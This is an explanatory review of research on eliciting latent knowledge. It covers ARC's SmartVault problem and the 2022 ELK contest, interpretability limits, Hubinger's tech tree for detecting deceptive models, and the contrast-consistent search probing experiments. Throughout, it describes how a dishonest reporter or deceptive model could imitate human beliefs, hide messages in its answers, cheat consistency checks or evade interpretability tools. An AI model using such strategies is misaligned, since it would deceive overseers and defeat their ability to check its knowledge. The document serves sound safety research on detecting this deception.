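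The bad reporter in this example still has to look for the truth, because that is often the quickest way to an answer. Christiano and colleagues hoped to exploit this by having people with AI assistants try to do well under the same penalty, using imitative generalization to discover useful methods. These methods would include direct translation, which people could keep while discarding the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues thought there was a less than 50% chance of improving the penalties enough for this to work.

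### Fitting only one predictor

A direct translator depends on how one particular predictor represents the world. For example, it might test for a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. Its answers would be meaningless for a predictor in which those variables stood for something else. A human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it would work with many different predictors. This suggests penalizing a reporter by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. Nobody can count those predictors, but training can estimate how easy it is to find another one for which the reporter's answers still look plausible.

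If people already know the human model, a translator between that model and the predictor also contains a good deal of information about the predictor. Specifying the predictor and translator together might therefore take fewer weights than specifying the predictor and a human simulator.

A bad reporter can avoid the penalty by storing a description of the predictor it expects. Before each answer, it checks a randomly chosen part of the actual predictor against that description. If the part matches, the reporter simulates a person, and if not, it answers with nonsense. It therefore works with only one predictor, and the check takes little extra time. Storing the description requires extra weights, but not many if the description is short. An enormous predictor can have a short description, as in the Game of Life, where three rules govern any number of cells.

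Real predictors may be different, because a model that predicts events in a room needs to know what rooms usually contain, including people and their psychology, and that knowledge takes a long description. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would make the method work but did not consider the question settled. They thought the penalty had significant promise when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they took to be the typical case. The penalty is therefore one of the stronger proposals for networks like today's, whose many weights have no known short description.

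### Consistency, and a telltale correlation

The remaining strategy compares a reporter's answers across many inputs. Two robberies might be almost identical, except that a person can see the tampering in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the visible case looks suspicious, even if each answer seems reasonable by itself. If developers choose the comparisons at random, a dishonest reporter has to give consistent answers across a vast number of possible combinations. A similar effect occurs in interactive proofs. A weak verifier can check far more claims by questioning two powerful provers who cannot communicate than by questioning one, because the two provers' answers have to be consistent even though neither knows what the other was asked.

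Christiano and colleagues gave a numerical example in which a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault prevents it. Over some range of inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Let X be a property of the vault's actions that looks innocent but helps to disable the camera, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, which corrupts nearby memory.

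When X holds, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering. A person can see that X holds but doesn't know why it matters, and assigns tampering a 1% chance. Both assign a 1% chance to a successful defence. The probability that the camera will show a safe diamond is therefore about 50% according to the predictor, but only about 2% according to the person.

The human simulator combines the predictor's forecast of the video with the person's interpretation of it. In half the cases the video shows a safe diamond. To the person, tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, so

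P(tampering | X) = P_AI(looks safe | X) × P_H(tampering | X, looks safe) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

and the same calculation gives 25% for a diamond that really is safe. Once one explanation accounts for the video, the person has no reason to suppose that the other is true as well. Christiano and colleagues put the human simulator's probability for both at 0.5%. (Multiplying out their figures gives about half that, which makes the pattern slightly stronger.) If the two events were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%.

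| Probability when X holds | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond really safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both, if independent | 0.5% | about 6% |

The human simulator's answers thus imply that tampering and real safety are both common but almost never occur together. This pattern comes from a person treating the two events as rival explanations for a surprising video, not from anything in the vault. In a real vault the events might not be independent, perhaps because the system has resources for only one of them. Even then, if the camera shows a safe diamond more often than people expect, the human simulator's answers would imply a stronger negative correlation than the direct translator's. If the camera shows one less often than they expect, the error is in the opposite direction.

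Developers could look for this pattern without understanding what X does. They would ask the reporter about X, tampering, safety and the diamond's appearance across many cases, and count how often each of the 16 combinations of true and false answers occurs. From these counts, they could tell whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe. They would then penalise the correlation that this mistake would produce.

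A bad reporter could get past the check by correcting its answers. It would start with the human simulator's probabilities and search for properties, like X, that would produce a telltale correlation. It would then adjust the probabilities of the two related events to push the correlation the other way, without changing its predictions about the video. After enough corrections, its answers might even look more consistent than the direct translator's.

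To do this, the reporter has to determine in which direction people are mistaken. It could do so by running the full predictor many times, but that might take more compute than honest translation. A model of intermediate size would take less. If the human model has size N and the predictor has size 10^12 × N, a model of size 2N might already be enough to identify many human errors, and the reporter could run it thousands of times using negligible compute by comparison.

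This cheating strategy is only a sketch, and nobody has written it as a working program. Christiano and colleagues called their argument very far from watertight. They suspected that some way to cheat always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, but cheating could still take too much computation to be practical. They were most excited about a related idea, examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, though it was still vague in 2021.

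### The 2022 contest

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to play the builder in a contest. It offered $5,000 for any strategy that survived all the known counterexamples, even if a new one could defeat it, and up to $50,000 for especially promising ideas. When ARC posted a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to deal with it too. Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest I am* (2022) that the contest existed mostly to find potential researchers for ARC.

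In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano had already answered some early suggestions that relied on extra sensors or experiments to expose tampering, or on covert tampering sharing some feature with visible tampering. The rules therefore required entrants to allow for an attack that replaces the vault's camera and controls with a convincing simulation, so that no later experiment reveals anything. Entrants also had to allow for covert attacks with no similarity to visible ones that a person could understand.

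The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round of its ELK contest and awarded $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The contest drew 197 entries in all, and ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. No entry won the maximum prize of $50,000. ARC grouped about 90% of the entries by the counterexamples that defeated them.

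One family of strategies was meant to make the reporter's answers depend on what really happened. Because a human simulator gives the same answers whenever two videos look the same, some entrants proposed rewarding answers that vary more. But a bad reporter could vary its answers by using the predictor's activations as random numbers to choose among stories a person would find believable.

A more popular version required the answers to be useful to a second AI, such as one that tries to reconstruct the predictor's activations. The reporter could then hide messages in its choice of words. If the rules fixed the wording, it could still hide them in answers that nobody can check, such as those about what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Banning irrelevant questions would not be enough, because in the difficult cases people can't check the answers about tampering either.

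Other entrants looked for signs of a human simulator inside the reporter. A simulator contains a model of people, so its activations should help another network predict what people will say. But training could produce a scrambled simulator whose workings are no use to any other network. If simulation takes much less computation than translation, it may still take less after the scrambling.

Sam Marks proposed that a small change in the world should not suddenly change the answers. Suppose a robber puts up the fake screen faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator describes the last two attempts in almost the same way, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". To use this idea, developers need a way to tell which states of the predictor represent similar worlds. A predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences could represent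 a very different room by adding the word "not", so similar activations may not represent similar worlds.

Several strategies restricted which of the predictor's activations the reporter could read. If the reporter selects the activations itself, the patient robber defeats the restriction again. If developers fix the selection in advance, they may leave out the facts an honest reporter needs, because a predictor might store a fact in a different place each time. Giving each of many reporters a random part of the predictor doesn't solve this, since any part that is enough for translation may also be enough for simulation.

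Another approach was to compress the predictor's state, in the hope of keeping the answers while removing the information needed to guess what people would believe. But the shortest encoding of the answers might come from first working out what people would believe and then encoding those beliefs, including the mistakes. ARC was unsure whether a network could do this with little computation. It expected the best practical compressor to translate the predictor's knowledge in some places and simulate human beliefs in others.

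Abram Demski proposed testing the reporter with imagined changes. Developers ask for the smallest change to the predictor's state that would make the reporter answer that someone has stolen the diamond. They then rerun the rest of the predictor's computation and ask further questions. People know what the change was supposed to mean, so they can judge whether the new answers fit. The counterexample is a reporter that reserves part of the predictor's state to store information for its own use. It writes the imagined event there, then reads it back and answers as a person who knew about that event would.

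Another strategy starts with a simple predictor, for which translation may be easy, and updates the reporter a little each time the predictor improves. Machine learning researchers commonly have a similar hope, that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest. The strategy can fail when the predictor acquires a completely new way of representing the world. In the Game of Life, for example, it might switch from tracking single cells to tracking moving objects. The reporter then has to learn to translate the new representation, and adding a human simulator for it may be simpler than learning that translation.

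Entrants also suggested having the predictor delegate part of its work to an assistant AI that reasons as people do, on the theory that the assistant should be most helpful when given an honest description of the room. But the predictor could get more help by falsely describing a computer in the corner of the room whose output is important. The assistant would then work out that output, which might be exactly the calculation the predictor needed.

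### One entrant's objection

An anonymous entrant known as P, who had won $10,000 in the first round, argued that ARC had misclassified another of P's proposals. The proposal reversed the usual direction of the reporter. A network learns to generate the predictor's activations *z* from a question *Q* and an answer *A*. To answer a new question, it applies Bayes' rule:

P(A | Q, z) ∝ P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A)

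The best answer is the one that makes the actual activations most probable, after allowing for how common each answer is. P argued that an honest generator can go straight from the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of a diamond. A dishonest one has to consider every situation in which a person would say "diamond", including a screen in front of the camera, which takes extra computation and gains nothing if all the training answers are correct.

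ARC had grouped the idea with proposals that hidden messages can defeat. P replied that this network learns to match the true distribution of activations, so hiding messages would only increase its loss. Christiano agreed that ARC might have misunderstood the entry, and that it looked more promising than the others in its group. He suspected that a counterexample like the patient robber would still work, but acknowledged that the sketch was not yet a formal description. P answered that the robber's shortcut would have no advantage when people are always right in training.

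Another reader worried that the network would associate "diamond" with both a real diamond and a picture of one. P thought this acceptable, because an AI using such a reporter would try to keep both in place. P's complaint about the classification seems fair, since the exchange produced no complete counterexample, but the proposal was far from a guarantee.

### The dispute over the worst case

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) counterexamples require several conditions at once. The predictor must be enormous but have a short description, and imitating people's reasoning must take little compute. Sometimes it must also be possible to predict what people will believe before the truth is settled. ARC acknowledged that such situations may or may not come up in practice. Someone building a detector could reasonably object that a method that fails only under these conditions might never fail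 on a real network.

The most extreme form of the scrambled human simulator counterexample uses a cryptographic method that makes a program's workings unreadable. One reader cited a 2017 trial in which scrambling a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all 1 took 23.5 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte program. ARC replied that scrambling should multiply the computation needed by a fixed factor, while the gap between simulation and translation could be arbitrarily large. That is a good reply if the standard is a guarantee, but it doesn't show that such a reporter is likely. ARC also thought that much simpler scrambling would defeat the proposals in question.

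In the discussion of the contest results, one of ARC's researchers wrote that they were unlikely to relax the problem until they found a fundamental reason the original version was impossible. A reader replied that this was a mistake because it ruled out the most promising solutions. Training data never fully determine a model, so a method must assume something about the model's structure, and no such assumption holds for every possible model. Friedl and colleagues later proved a similar result, that correct training answers alone cannot establish honesty.

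Christiano and colleagues favored the standard partly because they could test ideas quickly on paper, and partly because it let them study failures that the models of 2021 were too weak to show. They thought the messiness of real networks might delay these failures. As a caricature, a method that works for orderly predictors with up to 10^9 parameters might work for messy ones with up to 10^12.

These are good reasons for doing the theory, but they don't show how often the counterexamples would occur. Christiano and colleagues' own emergency plan was to use many reporters, with different combinations of the penalties, and to trust a warning from even one of them. Their reason was that a reporter that fails is more likely to repeat what a person would think than to invent a hidden danger. This reasoning breaks down if training rewards any of the reporters for being alarming.

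After the contest, about nine months into the work, one of ARC's researchers put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. By then ARC had mostly ruled out solving the problem with a simple trick, but it had not found a fundamental obstacle.

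## Does interpretability escape the problem?

Every strategy so far trains a reporter and then tries to stop it from imitating people. If researchers could use interpretability to understand how the predictor works, they could look up what it represents about the diamond instead of training a reporter. But Christiano and colleagues concluded, in an appendix to the 2021 report, that reading a network involves much the same difficulty as training a reporter.

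### Inventing the structure

Suppose one neuron in the predictor is active exactly when the predictor represents the diamond as being in the room. A researcher could examine the neurons one at a time, find this one and read it. Training the reporter with a penalty on the number of neurons it reads would lead it to the same neuron. Another neuron might represent whether a person would think the diamond is there, but a researcher should be able to tell the two apart by their connections. For instance, the second neuron would depend on what the camera shows, even when the thief has already left with the diamond.

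In the hard cases, a human concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's activations. If the predictor represents atoms, the researcher needs a formula that turns a huge list of numbers into "the diamond is there". At worst, this formula is more complex than the predictor itself, and then it can do the reasoning that the researcher hoped to find in the network. The activations may well contain enough information to reconstruct the video, so a long enough formula could recover it, compute what a person would conclude from it, and label the result "diamond". The label would match the truth in every case anyone could check, but the formula would be a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues warned that in such cases a reporter can easily make up the structure that researchers are looking for.

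A researcher would notice that the formula contained a model of people, and reject it, but only if the formula were short enough to read.

Someone therefore has to choose between interpretations that fit equally well. Christiano and colleagues expected the choice to depend on whether the interpretations of different parts of the network are consistent, and on whether an interpretation uses structure already in the network or builds the concept from scratch. These are essentially the consistency checks and penalties that ARC had tried on reporters. If someone could state the full rule for choosing, it would be a plausible solution to ELK, since developers could use it as a loss for training a reporter or to search for interpretations automatically. Without such a rule, researchers can't know whether a collection of methods that works on current models will work on more powerful ones.

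### How far the approaches are rivals

Christiano and colleagues considered eliciting latent knowledge and interpretability extremely closely related, and thought the more important difference was in method. ARC wanted to recover a predictor's knowledge regardless of how the predictor worked, while interpretability researchers studied how existing networks store knowledge and hoped to extend that understanding as models improved.

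One of Olah's ideas also has a similar aim to ELK. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes a "microscope AI", a predictive model that never acts in the world. People would look inside it to learn what it had learned, then use that knowledge in their own decisions. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give users all the linguistic knowledge the system had learned, rather than just translations. Olah generally agreed that such systems were unlikely to compete with AI agents.

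ELK tries to explain less than full interpretability does. It needs correct answers to plain questions, but nobody has to follow the computation behind them. The hardest step is the same for both approaches, because each needs a way to tell a real translation of the network's activations from an invented one. Both may succeed if networks store human concepts simply, and both may fail if those concepts are complicated functions of the activations.

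### The case for natural concepts

The most direct reply to ARC is that the hard cases may not occur, because networks tend to learn the concepts that people use. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the universality hypothesis, that similar features, connected in similar ways, form in different networks trained on different tasks. In four image networks with different designs, they had found neurons that detect curves and neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture. Some of these features also appeared in networks trained on pictures of places instead of the usual objects and animals.

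They described this evidence as anecdotal and explained that correlations between networks would not settle the matter, because a fur detector and a detector for a dog's body would be active on many of the same pictures even though they represent different things. A neuron for "diamond" and one for "looks like a diamond to a person" would present the same problem. Universality is also mainly a claim about resemblance between networks, which could all share concepts that people lack. Olah expected concepts to become more alien somewhere beyond human level.

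John Wentworth has developed a more mathematical form of the reply, often under the name natural abstraction. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, considered two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X_1 and X_2. Each agent explains the relation between the parts with a hidden variable, which need not be the same for both. They asked when Alice can be sure that her variable L is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. L must satisfy two conditions:

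P(X_1, X_2 | L) = P(X_1 | L) × P(X_2 | L)

L = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)

The first condition means that once L is known, one part gives no further information about the other. The second means that either part alone determines L. Temperature roughly satisfies both conditions for two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring either region gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the exact motions of the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in the other.

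The result holds because Bob's variable must also satisfy the first condition, so it contains all the information that the two parts share. Alice can work out L from either part, so L is shared information, and Bob's variable must determine it. The second condition is also necessary, because Bob might use X_1 as the hidden variable. Alice's L can be a function of X_1 only if X_1 alone determines it, and the same goes for X_2.

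The result still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. Suppose someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often in the first batch will usually do so in the second. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side comes up more often, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

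This gives some reason to expect that translation between different minds is possible. However, the theorem puts no limit on how complicated the function from Bob's variable to Alice's may be. If Bob's variable is the exact state of every molecule in one region, the temperature is a function of it, but Alice has to do all the computation. Bob could also store the temperature in encrypted form. The theorem therefore allows ARC's hard case, in which a translation exists but is too complicated to distinguish from a made-up one. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition against this case is that a system with limited room to pass information along will tend to represent the smallest variable that is sufficient. They acknowledge that agents would still have to find out which words refer to which variables.

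The SmartVault fits the theorem's conditions poorly. A convincing fake produces the same video as a real diamond, so nobody can tell from the video alone whether the diamond is there. And the plans that matter most are those where the predictor's forecast differs from what people expect. The theorem might still apply to other parts of the room where the two match, but someone would have to find those parts first.

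### Goals and plans

Honest answers to plain questions also leave out a model's goal and the circumstances in which it would act on that goal, both of which a complete explanation of the network would include. If a model proposes a harmless plan today while waiting for a better opportunity, the honest answers about that plan are all reassuring.

Hubinger (2022), in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, tried to work out how good interpretability would have to be to detect deceptive models. Hubinger distinguished understanding a particular part of a model ("best-case") from being able to tell whether a property exists anywhere in it ("worst-case"). Detecting deception requires the second, since the deceptive part might be the part that nobody understood. This use of "worst-case" is weaker than ARC's, because at the lower levels the tools only have to work on models that normal training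 would produce, and developers may choose designs that are easier to read. Hubinger also uses "deceptive" more narrowly, to describe a model that understands its training well enough to play along with it.

| Level | What researchers could do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of the main parts of a trained model |
| 2 | Understand why those parts developed during training |
| 3 | Train a model to have a property in some part, without training it to fool the tool that checks for the property |
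| 4 | Find out whether a non-deceptive model has a property anywhere |
| 5 | See why such properties, including goals, developed in a non-deceptive model |
| 6 | Reliably train such properties into or out of a model that never becomes deceptive |
| 7 | Do what level 5 allows even when the model is trying to evade inspection |
| 8 | Train deception out of a model that is already deceptive |

Hubinger placed a possible solution to ELK at level 4, as long as the model isn't trying to evade the tools. At that level, researchers could determine whether the model knows a given fact or contains a search for good plans. At level 5, they could also see goals form. But relying on either level alone would be unsafe, because researchers couldn't tell whether a model was deceptive, and so whether their tools worked on it.

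A deceptive model might need very little knowledge of the tools to evade them. It could rarely think about deception, or commit itself to behaving well until something very strange happens and only then reconsider. Hubinger compared this with people learning to beat a lie detector by reasoning about how it works. For this reason, he guessed that level 7 is harder than level 6. At level 6, the tools only have to withstand gradient descent, and researchers who had reached level 5 could follow its individual steps. An argument against this ranking is that gradient descent can change every weight directly and usually has far more computation available than the model does when it runs.

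Level 6 might be enough if researchers could rule out something that deception requires. For example, they might train a model never to plan far ahead. But such a model could still cooperate with later versions of itself, so they would need to be sure that deception really requires whatever they ruled out.

The ranking reflects one researcher's expectations. In 2022, Hubinger described progress on level 3 as essentially nonexistent. The ranking supports the claim that full interpretability could reveal more than narrow answers do, but it also implies that detecting a deceptive model's goals is harder than reading what a cooperative model knows. ARC's standard makes no exception for models that evade inspection, so meeting it would require more than Hubinger's level 4. And since "goal" and "plan" are human concepts too, someone reading them from a network still has to decide which interpretation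 is correct.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation of a network meets the usual standards of interpretability. They used networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR from simpler operations in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

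They listed every circuit in the network, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections that leads from the inputs to the output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation that fitted its activations. The circuits had about 536 valid interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in all.

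They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for it. To test a match, they changed a variable in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then checked whether both gave the same output. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations, possibly because the network then had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

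Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why. They also point out that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. It matters for ELK because the diamond's presence is an intermediate fact in the predictor's computation, and these explanations differ on such facts even though they give the same output.

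### A map that finds any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of ARC's worry about invented structure. It concerns the maps that researchers use to connect a network's activations with the variables of a proposed algorithm. Most work uses only linear maps, which multiply the activations by a table of numbers. Sutter, Minder and colleagues asked what happens when the map can be any reversible function.

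"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted nonlinear map from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables can match any network that performs a task to any algorithm for that task. The main assumption is that each layer's activations retain all the information in the input, which the map can then use to compute whatever the algorithm needs. The proof shows that such a map exists, but it requires perfect information about the network and amounts to extreme overfitting, so it doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from limited data.

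They therefore tried to train such maps. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. To test a map, they took the part of the activations that supposedly held this variable for one sentence and inserted it while the network processed another. If the map is right and the two sentences have different name orders, the network should now give the other name. The score is how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's after such a swap, measured on sentences not used to train the map.

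With a flexible map, the score reached 100% for language models with random weights. For a model with 410 million parameters, it was nearly perfect at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. An untrained network cannot have learned the algorithm, so the map must have supplied it. Linear maps scored close to 100% only once the model was fully trained, which suggests they detected something the model had learned.

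Researchers could use only simple maps, but Sutter and colleagues warn that a network may store some information in a form that a linear map can't read. They add that researchers who allow more complex maps have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept. Christiano and colleagues had found in 2021 that a rule for this was missing. ARC's complexity penalty is one attempt at such a rule, but it fails when the true translation is more complicated than a false one.

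The experiments show that a flexible interpreter can invent structure in real language models, but not that such an interpreter is needed to find what a trained model knows.

### Features that change on retraining

For large models, much of the hope of a full account has rested on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations *h* as a longer list *z*, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

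z = f(W_1 h + b_1)

ĥ = W_2 z + b_2

Training makes ĥ close to *h* while keeping only a few entries of *z* active at once. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers hope it corresponds to one concept, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

If the features belong to the model, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired up features between autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the two features' input weights pointed in nearly the same direction and their output weights did too. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Those with about 33,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M,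 shared 42%. Across nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in no other run.

Many of the unshared features had lower-quality explanations, but some looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but the nearest match in the other autoencoder was unrelated. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results, and earlier studies of it had found that more than 90% of features recurred. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

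Later work makes the disagreement look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features appeared in nearly all runs, while a smaller group appeared in almost none. Removing the stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to rare surface patterns, such as fragments of words. As a group, they covered much the same region of the activations in each run, so the autoencoders often seemed to be dividing the same region into different features.

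This suggests choosing between interpretations by trusting the features that recur. That is sensible for ordinary use, but a feature that tracked what people would believe might recur as reliably as one that tracked the truth. The unstable features could also matter more for deception than their average effect suggests. For example, a phrase that triggers a backdoor is a rare surface pattern, so removing a feature that responds to it would hardly affect predictions on ordinary text.

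Good explanations of features are also weaker evidence of what a model has learned than they seem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. They then had a language model describe each feature and measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones, especially for the larger models. Scores fell almost to chance only in a separate comparison that kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared. The explanations probably described patterns in the text that even a random network preserves.

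The random networks' features stayed tied to one or a few particular words at every layer, while the trained networks' features became less tied to particular words in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any interpretation with one from a random network. That comparison would expose structure that comes entirely from the data or the interpreter, but it wouldn't distinguish "diamond" from "looks like a diamond", because both interpretations would depend on what the trained model has learned.

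### Whether the hard case occurs

None of these experiments reproduces the situation ARC feared, in which a network uses a fact that people would get wrong, and a true and a false interpretation of the network agree in every case people can check. A direct test would need a model that contains information the people labelling its training data lack, and experimenters who know the right answers. The experimenters could then apply the usual standards only to cases the labellers understand, and see whether the interpretation selected is also right about the other cases.

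Some evidence suggests that language models store information more simply than they would in the worst case. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a pretrained large language model whose output depends on a variable stored in a non-linear form. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do use clearly non-linear forms, so gradient descent can produce them. The lack of known examples in large language models is encouraging for the models of 2025, but researchers have mostly used linear maps to look for concepts they already had words for, and such a search could easily miss a concept that people don't share.

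## Tests on language models: can what they know be read off?

ARC had asked for a method that would work on any network. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (December 2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tested how much was possible with existing language models. They tried to answer yes-or-no questions by training a probe on a model's activations, without using the model's own answers or labels showing which answers were correct.

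They left out the labels because a probe can learn the labellers' mistakes. In a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), Burns added that methods without labels should scale better and might recover beliefs that go beyond what people know.

### Contrast-consistent search

The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model processes both, and the researcher records its activations at the last word. The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word, so the researcher subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No"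 texts. The researcher hopes the main remaining difference is that one text is true and the other false.

A probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over all the questions, of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the loss includes a second term, which is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25.

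The loss is the same if the probe swaps true and false. Burns and colleagues handled this by scoring both readings on each test set and keeping the better one.

They tried CCS on six models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. On the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer over the other. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed a good deal of what the activations contained. The scores were modest and the models were far weaker than those of 2026, but at the time it was surprising that a method with no labels could match the models' own answers.

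Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This barely affected most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA may still have known the answers it got wrong, but correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had a similar effect on the models, so the extra text may simply have disrupted its answering. CCS also stayed accurate only when it used activations from the part of the network that processes the question. With activations from the part that produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

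None of these models was lying. Burns and colleagues knew of no test with a model that actively deceived anyone, and suggested testing CCS on such a model.

### Banana, shed and Alice

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the CCS loss has very little to do with truth. Take any property *h* that is either 0 or 1 for each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe give p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is then

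[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

because one of *h* and 1 − *h* is always zero. A probe that counts letters therefore gets a perfect score. They also proved that, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, any probe has a counterpart with the same loss that gives whatever answers one likes.

These results show that bad probes exist, but not that training would find one or that a simple linear probe could compute the property in question. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They took film reviews that CCS could classify well as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each one. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the probes had instead learned to tell the two words apart, some perfectly.

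In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion of each review as hers. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly at classifying the review itself. Another version never stated Alice's opinion of the text being classified. The prompt only explained, through examples, that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies, although they did well on other topics. They differed from the remaining probes only in their random starting weights. Simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer in this version.

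This is close to the SmartVault problem, where correct labels couldn't rule out the human simulator. In CCS, logical consistency can't distinguish what the model represents as true from what Alice thinks, because Alice's opinions are consistent too. If she thinks a review is positive, she doesn't also think it is negative. More rules of logic might exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but Farquhar and colleagues expected that any sensible person's opinions would still satisfy them.

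The resemblance isn't exact, because Alice was a character in the prompt and not one of the people checking the answers. The probes also may not have tracked Alice's opinion itself. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that a probe would get the same results if it only detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text.

Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so that people could list them and work out which one represented the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues expected many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet.

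They also found that CCS mostly agreed with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which the data vary most and does not use logic. In Burns and colleagues' results, a version of this technique reached 70.1% accuracy and CCS reached 71.2%, so the logical part of the loss seems to have contributed little. CCS finds the most prominent difference between the paired texts, and on ordinary datasets that difference is often which one is true.

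*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a fix: sort the pairs into groups with similar activations, then subtract a separate average for each group. If the groups are the "Banana" texts and the "Shed" texts, this removes the distraction, but it doesn't help the probe distinguish knowledge from the other remaining features.

### Quirky models

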